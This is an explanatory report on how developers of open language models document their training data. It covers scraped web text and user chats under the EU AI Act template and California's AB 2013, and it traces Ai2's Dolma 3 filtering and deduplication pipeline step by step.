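# Scraped web data and user data in the documentation of open language models

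## What do open language models publish about their training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from examples, which are called its training data. Developers measure this data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a large model is now trained on tens of trillions of them. Much of the text comes from the public web, and some can come from people who use the developer's own products. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, usually also publish documents about how they built them. Outsiders mostly have to rely on these documents to learn what a model was trained on.

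Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model starts with random parameters (the numbers that determine its output) and learns to predict the next token in a very large body of general text. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on a family of six models, describes this process unusually plainly. The largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. About 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining text are synthetic, meaning other language models generated them. A shorter stage, which the team calls mid-training, added about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

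Post-training then turns a general text predictor into something people can use. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model for five kinds of work, including search and tool use. Each copy attempted tasks, and the team reinforced the attempts that succeeded. The team then merged the copies and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Conversations with real users suit post-training well because they already consist of a request and a reply, but developers can also add them earlier.

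A trained language model contains no list of its training data. Training turns text into parameters, and the parameters do not link back to the source documents, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Tracing the Data Trail*. Researchers have recovered some training passages from model outputs, including passages with personal information, but these fragments do not amount to a complete list. Outsiders therefore need the developer to publish either the data itself or a record of its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was processed.

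### Open weights and open data

The word "open" covers two kinds of release. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also releases its data and code. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either the training data or enough information to rebuild it. Developers keep closed models on their own servers.

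DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a current open-weight example. Anyone can download the weights of its two versions, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains the architecture in great detail but has less than a page on how the company built its pretraining data. DeepSeek gives a total of more than 32 trillion tokens and a list of categories: mathematical content, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". The company says it filtered templated and mass-generated pages out of the web text, but it does not name any website, crawl or dataset in this section.

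K2-Horizon is fully open. The K2 Team released the weights, 380 intermediate checkpoints (copies of the models saved at different points in training), the training logs, the code and 21.6 terabytes of training data. The team documents the web portion with a list of nineteen named sources, including Wikipedia, the discussion site HackerNews, the question-and-answer network StackExchange and several large web archives. The definition's clause about rebuilding applies to the mid-training and post-training data, which others can regenerate with software the team provides. Olmicro, an even newer set of five small models from the American research institute Ai2, also comes with training data and code, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026.

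Some releases fall in between. The developers of Soofi S, a German and English model, describe it as fully open and promise a full account of each data source. But they bought some of the text under commercial licences, and for that text *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives only aggregate statistics and its exact share of the mixture, so readers cannot inspect the text itself.

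Many people call any downloadable model "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) objects to this because the definition kept by the Open Source Initiative, a standards body for software licences, also asks for information about the data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "open weights" and "open source/reproducible". The distinction has become more pressing. In 2025, people downloaded open-weight models more often than truly open-source ones for the first time, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of the complete download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models and a million datasets. Chinese families such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek hold most of the top places in popularity, according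 to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网.

### Where developers describe their data

The longest document is usually the technical report, which the developer's researchers write mainly for other researchers and engineers. It covers architecture, training method, data and test results. No rule sets how much of it must cover data. In the K2-Horizon report, the two chapters on data run to nearly seventy pages, but most of those pages cover synthetic text and practice tasks, and only a few cover web data.

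A model card is much shorter. It appears next to the download button on Hugging Face, and the developer writes it for people deciding whether and how to use the model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness testing. A card normally gives the model's intended uses, known limitations, test scores and licence, and may include a few lines on training data and a link to the technical report. It also has structured fields that software can read, such as the name of the base model if the model was adapted from another.

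Dataset cards describe a collection of data for people who might train on it or study it. Whoever compiled the collection writes the card, and this is often someone other than the model's developer. Dataset cards are based on two proposals, the data statements of Bender and Friedman (2018) and the datasheets of Gebru and colleagues (2021). A good card covers sources, collection method, filtering, size, languages and licence. A developer that keeps its corpus private has no reason to write one, so many open-weight models have no dataset card for their training data.

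Lawyers in a different part of the company write the privacy policy, for regulators and for users of a product such as a chatbot app. The policy normally describes what data the company collects, why, how long it keeps the data and what users can demand. Training may be one of the purposes. But because the policy covers a service rather than a specific model, as a report or model card does, it can allow training on chats without identifying which model was trained on them.

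The newest kind of documentation is the public summary, which EU law has required from providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the law, a provider is the organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Providers base the summary on the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). The form begins with the identity of the provider and the model, the types of content, the overall size of the data and links to earlier versions. Later fields sort the material by origin, with separate headings for scraped web content and user data. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the summary as a "common minimal baseline". The intended readers include people with no technical training. MLex's *AI providers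 get new EU template to disclose content* (2025) mentions rights holders and data subjects, who are the people the personal data is about.

Anyone looking for one fact may have to go through several of these documents. Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) give an example in *ES-Trace*, a study of models that write code. A tool that compiles inventories from model cards recorded the energy use of OLMo 2, an older Ai2 model, as missing, although the figure was in the technical paper the tool had linked to. DeepSeek writes that V4 builds on the pretraining data of V3 and largely keeps its processing steps, so a reader also has to open the V3 report and guess how much still applies. Xu and colleagues add that developers share documents across model families and revise them without changing the model. A sentence about data may therefore be accurate but describe a different version of the model from the one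 the reader is using.

### A forum comment and a chatbot message

A web crawler is a program that fetches a web page, stores its text, and follows its links to fetch more pages. Some developers run their own crawlers, but many start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has gathered billions of pages and releases them in dated snapshots. Common Crawl supplied 85.3% of the three trillion tokens in Dolma, the well-documented corpus for Ai2's first OLMo models, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers in other fields. Islam and Zaman point out that readers who know only that a developer used Common Crawl can't tell which pages the developer selected or how it processed them.

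Suppose a man posts a comment on a gardening forum about how he digs with a bad back. He uses a nickname but mentions his village and his employer. The comment is user-generated content, which means something a person publishes online, on any company's site. A crawler collects the comment, and the next year it may be in a Common Crawl snapshot. A university group may then make a cleaned dataset from the snapshot, and a developer he has never heard of may train a model on that dataset. The forum's operator could have tried to prevent this with robots.txt, a file in which a site tells automated crawlers what they may fetch, but the file is only a request that a crawler can ignore. The man cannot edit the file because it belongs to the site. Deleting his comment would not remove the copies that others have already taken.

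User data is data that a developer collects from people who use its own products, such as a message asking its chatbot for advice. The message never appears on the web, so crawlers can't find it and outside archives hold no copy. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish training data from what users enter into a finished model, which doesn't change the model's weights. The message becomes training data only if the developer stores it and uses it in a later training run. The user has an account with the developer, has accepted its terms and may have a setting to refuse such use. When people download an open model and run it on their own machines, their messages need not reach the developer, so developers of open models get chats mainly from the apps and services they host themselves.

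The two examples differ in who could write the record. Several organisations handled the forum comment, and each knows only its own step, but the original page was public, so an outsider with access to the dataset could look for the comment. Only one company knows what happened to the chat message at each step, and nobody outside that company can check.

These categories sometimes overlap. When a company that runs a social network trains on its members' public posts, the text is both user-generated content and user data. A chat that somebody pastes into a forum becomes web text. Much of what looks like conversation in a training set involves no people. The K2 Team made 8.1 million tutoring dialogues by having one copy of a model play the teacher and another the student, then labelled the teacher's messages as the user's turns. A developer's statement that it trained on "conversations" therefore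 doesn't establish whether it used anybody's chats.

Both of the man's texts contain personal data, which EU law defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Even if he uses a nickname, a neighbour may recognise him from his village, employer and bad back. The definition also covers the text he published himself, so personal data overlaps with the other categories.

### Who wants to know

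Authors, publishers and other rights holders want to know whether a developer used their work, so that they can ask for payment, object or sue. People like the man on the forum may want to know whether a company holds their words and whether they can still get them removed. Removal is hard after training, and Hohensinner and colleagues found no general method for erasing one person's data from a trained model. Researchers need the information to interpret test results, since a high score means little if the test questions were in the training data. Developers who build products on someone else's model inherit its gaps and perhaps its legal risks, and knowing what is over-represented in the data helps them anticipate where the model will fail. These interests can conflict with those of the model's developer. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* describes a trend towards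 sharing less about training data, with the threat of copyright lawsuits commonly cited as a reason, and argues that this harms researchers, auditors and affected people.

Scraped web text and user data may be the two hardest kinds of training data for developers of open models to describe. Web text is vast and passes through many hands, and a company cannot publish its users' chats without exposing the users. But a developer that ran a crawler can count the pages it took from each site, and a developer that trained on chats knows which product they came from and over what period. Developers could publish these details without releasing any of the text. It is unclear whether the gaps in their documents come from real difficulty or from choice, and the answer affects what people who need the information can reasonably ask for.

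## What does the law ask developers to say about scraped data and user data?

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content. Unlike technical reports and model cards, whose contents developers choose, the summary must follow the European Commission's template. It must cover all training data, from pretraining to post-training, whether or not copyright protects it. It doesn't have to cover web pages that the model looks up while answering a question, unless the model later learns from them.

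"Sufficiently detailed" is vague, but Recital 107 of the Act gives some guidance. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They aren't binding by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. Recital 107, which the European Commission quotes in its notice on the template, describes a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights, for example by listing the main data collections and explaining the other sources in prose, while taking account of providers' trade secrets. A novelist would need a list of works to find out whether a company used her book, but the Commission decided that such a list would go beyond a summary, and the template doesn't require one.

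Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from this one, because releasing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law (Recital 104, on the European Commission's website). That reasoning fits DeepSeek-V4, whose report names no website or crawl. The legislators made no exception for fully open models, so even a provider that publishes its entire dataset has to fill in the form. Someone who modifies an open-weight model heavily enough to become the provider of the result reports only the data used for the modification and names the original model.

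### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The duty began on August 2, 2025 for models placed on the EU market on or after that date. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. They may leave out information that they can't find, or that would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they state and justify the omission.

Nobody could enforce these rules for the first year. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, received its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can now demand documents, test models, order corrections and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million, which must include most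 university groups and start-ups that release open models. The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works are in the data.

The later deadline for older models can leave gaps in the documentation of newer ones. A provider that builds a new model on one already on the EU market may limit the new summary to the additional data and link to the original model's summary. If the original came out before August 2025, its summary may not exist until August 2027. Until it does, readers have a summary of only the added data, not of the web text used to train the original. Open Future, which had drafted a stricter template with the Mozilla Foundation, warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) that providers might also present new releases as updates of old models to claim the later date.

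The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change any of these rules. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mainly postpones the requirements for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so Article 53 keeps its original wording. It also does not change the article on fines for model providers or the dates of 2025, 2026 and 2027.

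### What goes in each field

The template sorts training data by how the provider got it. The most relevant headings are publicly available datasets (field 2.1), scraped data (2.3) and user data (2.4). Other headings cover private datasets, synthetic data and any remaining data. The amount of detail required varies greatly between headings.

| | Publicly available datasets (2.1) | Scraped data (2.3) | User data (2.4) |
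|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Name and link for each dataset above 3% | Top 10% of domains by size | General description of the products or services |
| Method | How the provider selected parts of a large dataset, if it used only parts | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour | Nothing |
| Collection period | Approximate dates, if known, for some datasets | First and last month | Nothing |
| Content | General description of the smaller datasets | Comprehensive description, including types of website | Nothing |
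| Modality (text, images, audio, video) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A crawler's "behaviour" includes whether it follows robots.txt and whether it accesses pages behind paywalls or passwords. The Commission suggests categories for the types of website, such as news, blogs, forums, social media and government portals. Providers describe how they handle opt-outs in a separate field near the end of the form.

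Under the heading for public datasets, the 3% threshold is a share of the provider's public data in each modality after filtering, not of all its training data. If a provider has 10 trillion tokens of public text after filtering, it must name and link every dataset that contributes more than 300 billion of them. At most 33 datasets can pass that threshold, and it is possible that none will. A provider that mixed fifty datasets of 200 billion tokens each would not have to name any of them. Real mixtures are usually more lopsided (Common Crawl made up 85.3% of Dolma), so in practice providers will have to name the biggest web archives but not the small, distinctive collections. A set of 5 billion tokens of posts from patient forums would go into the general description, however sensitive the posts were. The Commission suggests that this description could mention personal data but does not require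 it.

Providers may not split a dataset to get under the threshold. However, a provider that used sixty of Common Crawl's dated snapshots, all of equal size, could argue that each is a separate dataset with less than 2% of the total. The ban on splitting suggests that the Commission would treat them as one dataset, but the template does not state this directly.

### The domain list

The template's most specific requirement about scraped data is a list of domains. A provider that crawled one million domains and used their content must list the 100,000 that supplied the most content. Small and medium-sized companies must list 5% of their domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. A small company with the same crawl would therefore list 1,000 domains rather than 50,000. The 1,000-domain cap applies to any crawl of more than 20,000 domains. The 2026 amendments give several concessions to companies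 that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized enterprise, but they don't extend the shorter list to these companies.

The ranking favours large sites. A few sites usually supply much of the text in a crawl, so a list of 100,000 domains may well account for most of it, but the gardening forum with the man's comment about his bad back is probably among the other 900,000. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer rights holders and others with a legitimate interest who ask about unlisted domains. The list also gives only domains in the form "example.com", so a personal blog hosted on a big blogging platform appears only as the platform, and the list doesn't show how many pages the provider took from each site.

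The wording is very open to interpretation. Providers have to rank domains by the size of the content scraped, "in a representative manner across all modalities". Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported about two weeks after publication that it was unclear whether this meant a separate ranking for each modality or one pooled ranking, and how to measure size. The European Commission was preparing further guidance at the time. Its Q&A page repeats the 10% figure but doesn't answer either question.

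The choice can change the list completely. If a crawl took text from 900,000 domains and video from 100,000 others, separate rankings would list 90,000 text sites and 10,000 video sites. If the provider pools the domains and ranks them by file size, video sites could take all 100,000 places, because video files are much larger than pages of text. If it ranks them by number of files, text sites could take nearly every place. Open Future had proposed a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality, which would have avoided the problem. It complains that companies can now disclose as little as possible by choosing the measure.

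Most open language models are trained mainly on text, so the question of modality matters less for them. A second uncertainty, whether size is measured before or after filtering, also affects text. The template explicitly defines the size of public datasets as their size after filtering. For domains, it refers to the content "scraped" but also limits the list to content that the provider used for training. If a developer crawled a million domains and its filters removed everything from 600,000 of them, it could read the rule as requiring it to name either 100,000 domains or 40,000.

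### User data and trade secrets

In the field on user data, the provider first answers yes or no to whether it trained on data from people's interactions with its AI model, and whether it trained on data from its other products, such as an email service or a social network. If either answer is yes, the provider describes the products in general terms and ticks the modality of the data. Further detail is optional. The field does not cover data that users licensed to the provider in a commercial agreement, or customer data used to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

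These questions are useful but limited. When a privacy policy permits training on chats without specifying whether it happens, users can learn from a "no" in a model's summary that the company did not do it for that model. A "yes" is much less informative. One company might have trained on a few thousand messages from volunteer testers and another on five years of conversations from a hundred million people, and both could answer "yes, our chatbot app, text". The form has no field for the period, the number of users, their countries, any filtering of names and addresses, or whether people could refuse. The provider gives the latest month in which it collected data, but only for the training data as a whole.

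The European Commission justifies these differences in detail largely by the need to protect trade secrets. According to its notice, it required specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights, and otherwise kept the sources and the providers' curation methods confidential. For data licensed commercially from rights holders, a provider only confirms that it has such agreements and gives the modality, since the rights holders already know what they signed. Providers give more detail about public datasets because those are public anyway. The domain list is a compromise in which providers disclose the largest domains and keep the rest private. Providers also don't have to reveal the proportions of their data mixture. They report the total amount of text in one of three ranges. The highest range covers anything above 10 trillion tokens, so it includes both the largest K2-Horizon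 model, at 15.1 trillion, and DeepSeek-V4, at 32 trillion.

The notice calls for only "minimal information" about user data and gives no specific reason. One possible reason is that users already have a direct relationship with the company. The European Commission's questions and answers point out that the template doesn't require the disclosure of any personal information, and refer readers to providers' privacy statements for more on personal data. But those statements need not identify the model, so they may not supply the missing details. Trade secrets also seem unlikely to explain the missing dates. A company that ran a crawler has to publish the months in which it ran, and a rival would hardly learn more from the months in which a company collected chats. Publishing those months would not expose any user either.

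### How the categories change what readers learn

The template's headings depend on who compiled the data, which greatly affects what readers learn about web text. Data belongs under scraped data only if the provider collected it or had someone else collect it. The template names Common Crawl snapshots as an example of a publicly available dataset. It defines a dataset as a single, pre-packaged collection, and filtering that collection does not create a new dataset.

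A provider that downloads and filters Common Crawl therefore reports it as a public dataset. It gives the dataset's name and a link, and if it used only part of the archive, it explains its general approach to selecting that part. For this text, the provider does not have to list domains, name a crawler, or describe how the crawler behaved.

The rule treats two developers differently even if they end up with the same pages from the same million domains. A developer that ran its own crawler must list 100,000 domains, while one that took the pages from Common Crawl can name the archive and link to it. The link is of some use, because anyone can look up which domains are in a Common Crawl snapshot. But the archive contains far more than the developer kept, and only the developer knows which sites passed its filters. It could count the domains in its filtered text about as easily as the developer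 with its own crawler could. The rule also gives developers a small reason to prefer an archive to their own crawler, although cost probably matters more.

A provider that buys scraped text may disclose even less. If a data broker had already crawled the web and sold the result to several developers, the text would seem to belong under private datasets from third parties. The provider has to name such a dataset only if its existence is publicly known, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. If the broker ran the crawl on the provider's instructions, the provider has to report the text as scraped data, with a domain list. A reader of the summary could not easily tell whether the provider had classified the text correctly.

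The man's comment on the gardening forum could fall under any of these headings. It is part of a public dataset if the developer got it through Common Crawl, scraped data if the developer's own crawler fetched it, and user data if the developer owns the forum. When a dataset fits more than one category, the provider chooses the most relevant one and reports the dataset only there. Readers therefore can't find out in one place how much user-generated content a model learned from, and a provider that answers "no" to both questions on user data may still have trained the model on people's posts and conversations.

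### California's version

California has a broader law with less specific requirements. *Civil Code section 3111*, passed as Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law has no general exemption for open-weight models or small companies.

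AB 2013 lists twelve topics that developers have to cover. They have to give the sources or owners of their datasets, state whether the datasets include personal information, and say when the data was collected and whether collection continues. They also have to give the dates on which they first used each dataset, the approximate number of data points and any cleaning they did. The law requires much less about scraped data than the EU template does, because it doesn't cover crawlers or domains. It requires somewhat more about user data. Chats are treated like any other dataset, so a developer that trained on them has to say when they were collected, which the EU template doesn't require.

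How much this adds depends on what counts as "high-level". The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* that a phrase like "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" might or might not be enough. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, including information from users, and dates the start of collection to around 2018. That date applies to the company as a whole, so it doesn't help anyone work out whether a particular year's chats went into a particular model. The question about personal information is not very informative either, because the accurate answer for any large collection of web text is yes.

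Neither law gives outsiders a way to inspect the data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish documents that describe a dataset from access to the dataset itself, which can be as limited as a service that checks whether a given web page is in it. They classify the current requirements on personal information as description. They also argue that such descriptions are very hard to verify from the finished model, because a model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, and questioning a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data.

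AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no enforcer. According to Popular AI, an analysis for a state legislative committee identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Department of Justice has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosures.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. It later added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual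 information about a product. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta describes them as "classic commercial speech", which US courts protect less strongly than other speech.

In March 2026 the district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but to get a suspension the company had to show that it probably would. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The lack of specifics is a problem for the trade-secret argument more widely, since California's lawyers say xAI has yet to identify a single secret that a high-level summary would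 force it to publish. But the twelve topics are open-ended, and when the federal appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026, one judge asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers still have to comply in the meantime.

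## How does web text become training data, and what is lost from the record?

Developers can describe only what they recorded or can still work out. A web page goes through many steps before a model trains on it, and at each one the developer can lose track of facts that other people want, such as who wrote the text, what licence it was under, or why a filter removed it. Dolma 3, the text collection behind Ai2's Olmo 3 models, is a useful example because Ai2 released the data and code and counted the documents left after most steps. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents from Common Crawl and trained on about 1% of them (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

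| Step | Web documents left | What a developer could record | What often goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | 252.6 billion | Snapshot, address, crawl date | Author, licence, publication date |
| Filtering by rules and language | 38.7 billion | Each removed address and the filter responsible | Everything except the totals |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | The addresses of all copies | All addresses but one |
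| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | The addresses of all versions | Older versions |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | The position of each cut | The passages |
| Choosing the training mixture | At most 3.15 billion | How often each page appears | Which pages the model actually saw |

### From the web to the archive

Common Crawl is only a sample of the web. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, interviewed its director and its main engineer, who reject the popular idea that the archive is a copy of the internet. In August 2023, Common Crawl's database listed 25 billion addresses, and each crawl stops at about 3 billion pages. The crawler is more likely to visit domains that other sites can reach in few links, and it takes more pages from them.

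A snapshot therefore contains many pages from Wikipedia and perhaps a handful from the gardening forum where the man wrote about his bad back. The next snapshot may have different pages from the forum or none, since only about half the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared before. The forum is one of a huge number of small sites, known as the long tail of domains, that each supply a few pages. There are too many to describe in prose, but the archive stores the address of every page.

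The archive also stores the time of each visit and the page's HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page. It has no separate fields for author, licence or publication date. If a page gives these, they are somewhere in the HTML.

### Extraction and filtering

Extraction turns the HTML into plain text and is meant to leave out menus, adverts and footers. Common Crawl provides the original pages in WARC files and its own plain-text version in WET files. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish model, gives leftover menu text as the reason for avoiding the WET files. Ettinger and colleagues write in their main text that they extracted Dolma 3 from WARC files, but in an appendix that they used WET files. The appendix is probably wrong, because their extraction tool, Resiliparse, works on HTML, which WET files don't contain.

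Text extraction removes much of the information about a page's origin. *CORTEX* (2026), a paper on another web corpus, reports that Resiliparse does not reliably capture publication dates, so that corpus needed a second tool for them. Copyright notices and licence links are often in the footer, which a good extractor removes. The crawl date survives, but it shows only that the text existed by then, so a comment from 2009 can have a crawl date of 2023.

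Ai2 then ran a series of simple filters. A blocklist of web addresses removed 2.3 billion documents, such as spam and adult pages. Limits on length removed 103.4 billion, about 40% of the total, and a rule against pages with too many symbols or too few letters removed another 56.5 billion. Other filters removed repetitive pages, pages with little on them except phrases like "items in cart", non-English pages, and pages with many suspicious sentences.

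These counts are unusually detailed, but readers learn little from them about what kinds of page were removed. Ettinger and colleagues give a single total for the very short and very long documents that the length filter removed. The figures also don't quite add up, because the separate removals total 216.9 billion documents, 3 billion more than the difference between the starting and final sizes.

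Each count also depends on the order of the filters, because a filter can only remove what earlier ones have left. Ai2 ran the English filter late to save computing time, and that filter removed 6.2 billion documents. Earlier filters may already have removed many pages in other languages, so this count doesn't show that 98% of the archive was in English. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German model, describes running the language filter first. Of 2.3 billion documents in one snapshot, that filter identified 19.2 million as German, and 1.87 million were left after all the other steps.

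A developer could keep a list of every removed address and the filter that removed it. For Dolma 3, at about 100 bytes per address, the list would be roughly 21 terabytes, less than the 36.5 terabytes of web text that Ai2 kept. A table of removals by domain would be far smaller, and the forum's operator could use it to see how many of the forum's pages had failed each filter.

### Deduplication

The same text often appears at many addresses, and the crawler returns to the same pages for years. Developers remove most of the copies because a model gains less from each repetition. Ai2 first computed a short code, called a hash, from the text of each document. Identical documents get identical hashes, so Ai2 kept one document per hash.

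Ai2 then looked for near-copies, such as an article that two sites publish with different headers. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of short token sequences that two documents share divided by the number that appear in either. Ai2 aimed to group documents with a similarity of 0.8 or more and kept one from each group. It split the collection into 32 parts for this step, so near-copies in different parts could both remain.

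Ai2 chose "arbitrarily" which exact copy of a document to keep, and among near-copies it kept the one with the latest crawl date. Suppose a local newspaper publishes an article and twenty other sites reprint it. The copy Ai2 keeps may come from any of the twenty-one sites, so the newspaper's domain could be missing from the record even though its article is in the data. A publisher's absence from a domain list therefore doesn't show that the developer left out its work. Ai2's released data includes the number of exact copies of each document but not their addresses.

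Some developers choose more deliberately which copy of a text to keep. *Latxa* (2024), a report on a Basque model, describes a rule that favours copies from curated sources such as Wikipedia over copies from large web crawls. This makes the recorded source more reliable, but only when a curated copy exists.

Developers also mean different things by "deduplicated". Ai2 compared hashes across all 104 of its snapshots to find duplicates. CORTEX's developers, inspired by the FineWeb dataset, remove exact copies only within each snapshot, so anyone who combines several snapshots may get the same page several times. FineWeb's developers had reason to be cautious about deduplicating across snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that when they removed near-copies across 96 snapshots, the text they kept from one 2013 snapshot produced a worse model than the text they removed.

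Finally, Ai2 removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words, which cut the text by 14%. Ettinger and colleagues write in the main text that at least one occurrence of each passage survives, but they write in the appendix that they removed every occurrence. If they did remove every occurrence, a poem that hundreds of sites quote could be missing from the web data.

### Mixing, repetition and rewriting

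Ai2 sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and used a classifier, a small program trained on examples, to score their quality. The examples of good text came mostly from questions and answers, including WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. A page therefore scores well if it resembles a helpful answer. CCNet, an older web corpus, instead used filters trained on Wikipedia, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Dolma* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first corpus, describes the criteria behind such filters as "inherently ideological".

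Real users' chats from WildChat helped determine which web pages Olmo 3 was trained on, although the chats were not part of the pretraining text. A reader who saw only the list of pretraining sources would not learn this.

Within each topic, Ai2 discarded the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and repeated the best ones up to seven times. To decide how much of each topic to include, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured their test results and calculated which mixture should work best. The chosen mixture contains much more science and software text than the pool does. The team used an older dataset to work out these proportions for the web text and expected them to suit the new one.

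The final mixture has 4.51 trillion tokens of web text, about half as many as the pool. Ettinger and colleagues count 3.15 billion web documents in the mixture. They describe their counts as unique documents, but the counts seem to include repeats, since the mixture has more than four times as many documents from one set of mathematics pages as the pool does.

A page can therefore be in the published pool even though the model did not train on it during pretraining. This would happen to the man's comment if it passed every filter but scored in the bottom 40% of its topic, home and hobbies. Ai2's dataset card for *Dolma 3 Pool* opens with a notice about this difference and directs readers to the training mixture.

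Some web text is rewritten before a model trains on it. For mid-training, Ai2 selected academically relevant sections of Reddit and used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to turn posts and comments into multiple-choice questions. These questions supplied 5.9% of the 100 billion tokens in that stage. A question may depend entirely on what one commenter knew, but a search of the training data for the commenter's own words would probably find nothing.

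### Why "Common Crawl" is not yet a description

Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models. Developers who name it as their source may still have very different data. Ai2 trained on about 1% of the documents from more than eleven years of crawls, while the German team kept 0.08% of the snapshot in its example. Baack points out that some developers don't reveal which snapshots they used.

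Many developers also start from web text that somebody else has already filtered. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) traces the web text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, through three earlier collections. DCLM-Pool contains the raw text from Common Crawl. Simple filters reduced it to DCLM-RefinedWeb. After deduplication, a quality classifier selected the top 10%, and this subset, DCLM-Baseline, became OLMo 2's web text.

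Similar chains are common. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that scored highly for educational quality, and FineWeb is itself a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). The developers of MoganBert-TR filtered the Turkish part of FineWeb2 again. Even the scientific papers from arXiv in Dolma 3 came through two earlier datasets. A reader who wants to know what the filters removed has to find the documentation for every dataset in the chain, because good documentation of the final dataset can't fill gaps in the earlier records.

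### One site, many authors

Web addresses are better preserved than most other details, but they don't reliably show who owns the text. In December 2025, the most frequent domains in Common Crawl included blogspot.com, fandom.com and ebay.com, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Each hosts text by thousands of people. On blogspot.com, one blogger may publish under a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse on certain conditions, while another reserves all rights, but a count by domain groups them together.

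A dataset's licence doesn't settle the rights in the texts it contains. Ai2 released Dolma 3 under a single open licence, which covers only the collection. The CORTEX paper gives Common Crawl's terms of use under "Data License", but Common Crawl did not write the pages and can't license them on behalf of the people who did.

Developers can recover some licences automatically, because many sites mark them in the HTML. Ai2's *Dolma Creative Commons Common Crawl*, an unfinished dataset, has 5.5 million English documents with such licences from the oldest snapshot in Dolma 3. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) relies on hand-checked licence labels for its question-answering datasets and similar collections, which are few enough for people to review. Checking 3 billion web pages this way would take one person more than 5,000 years at one minute per page.

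### What audits found

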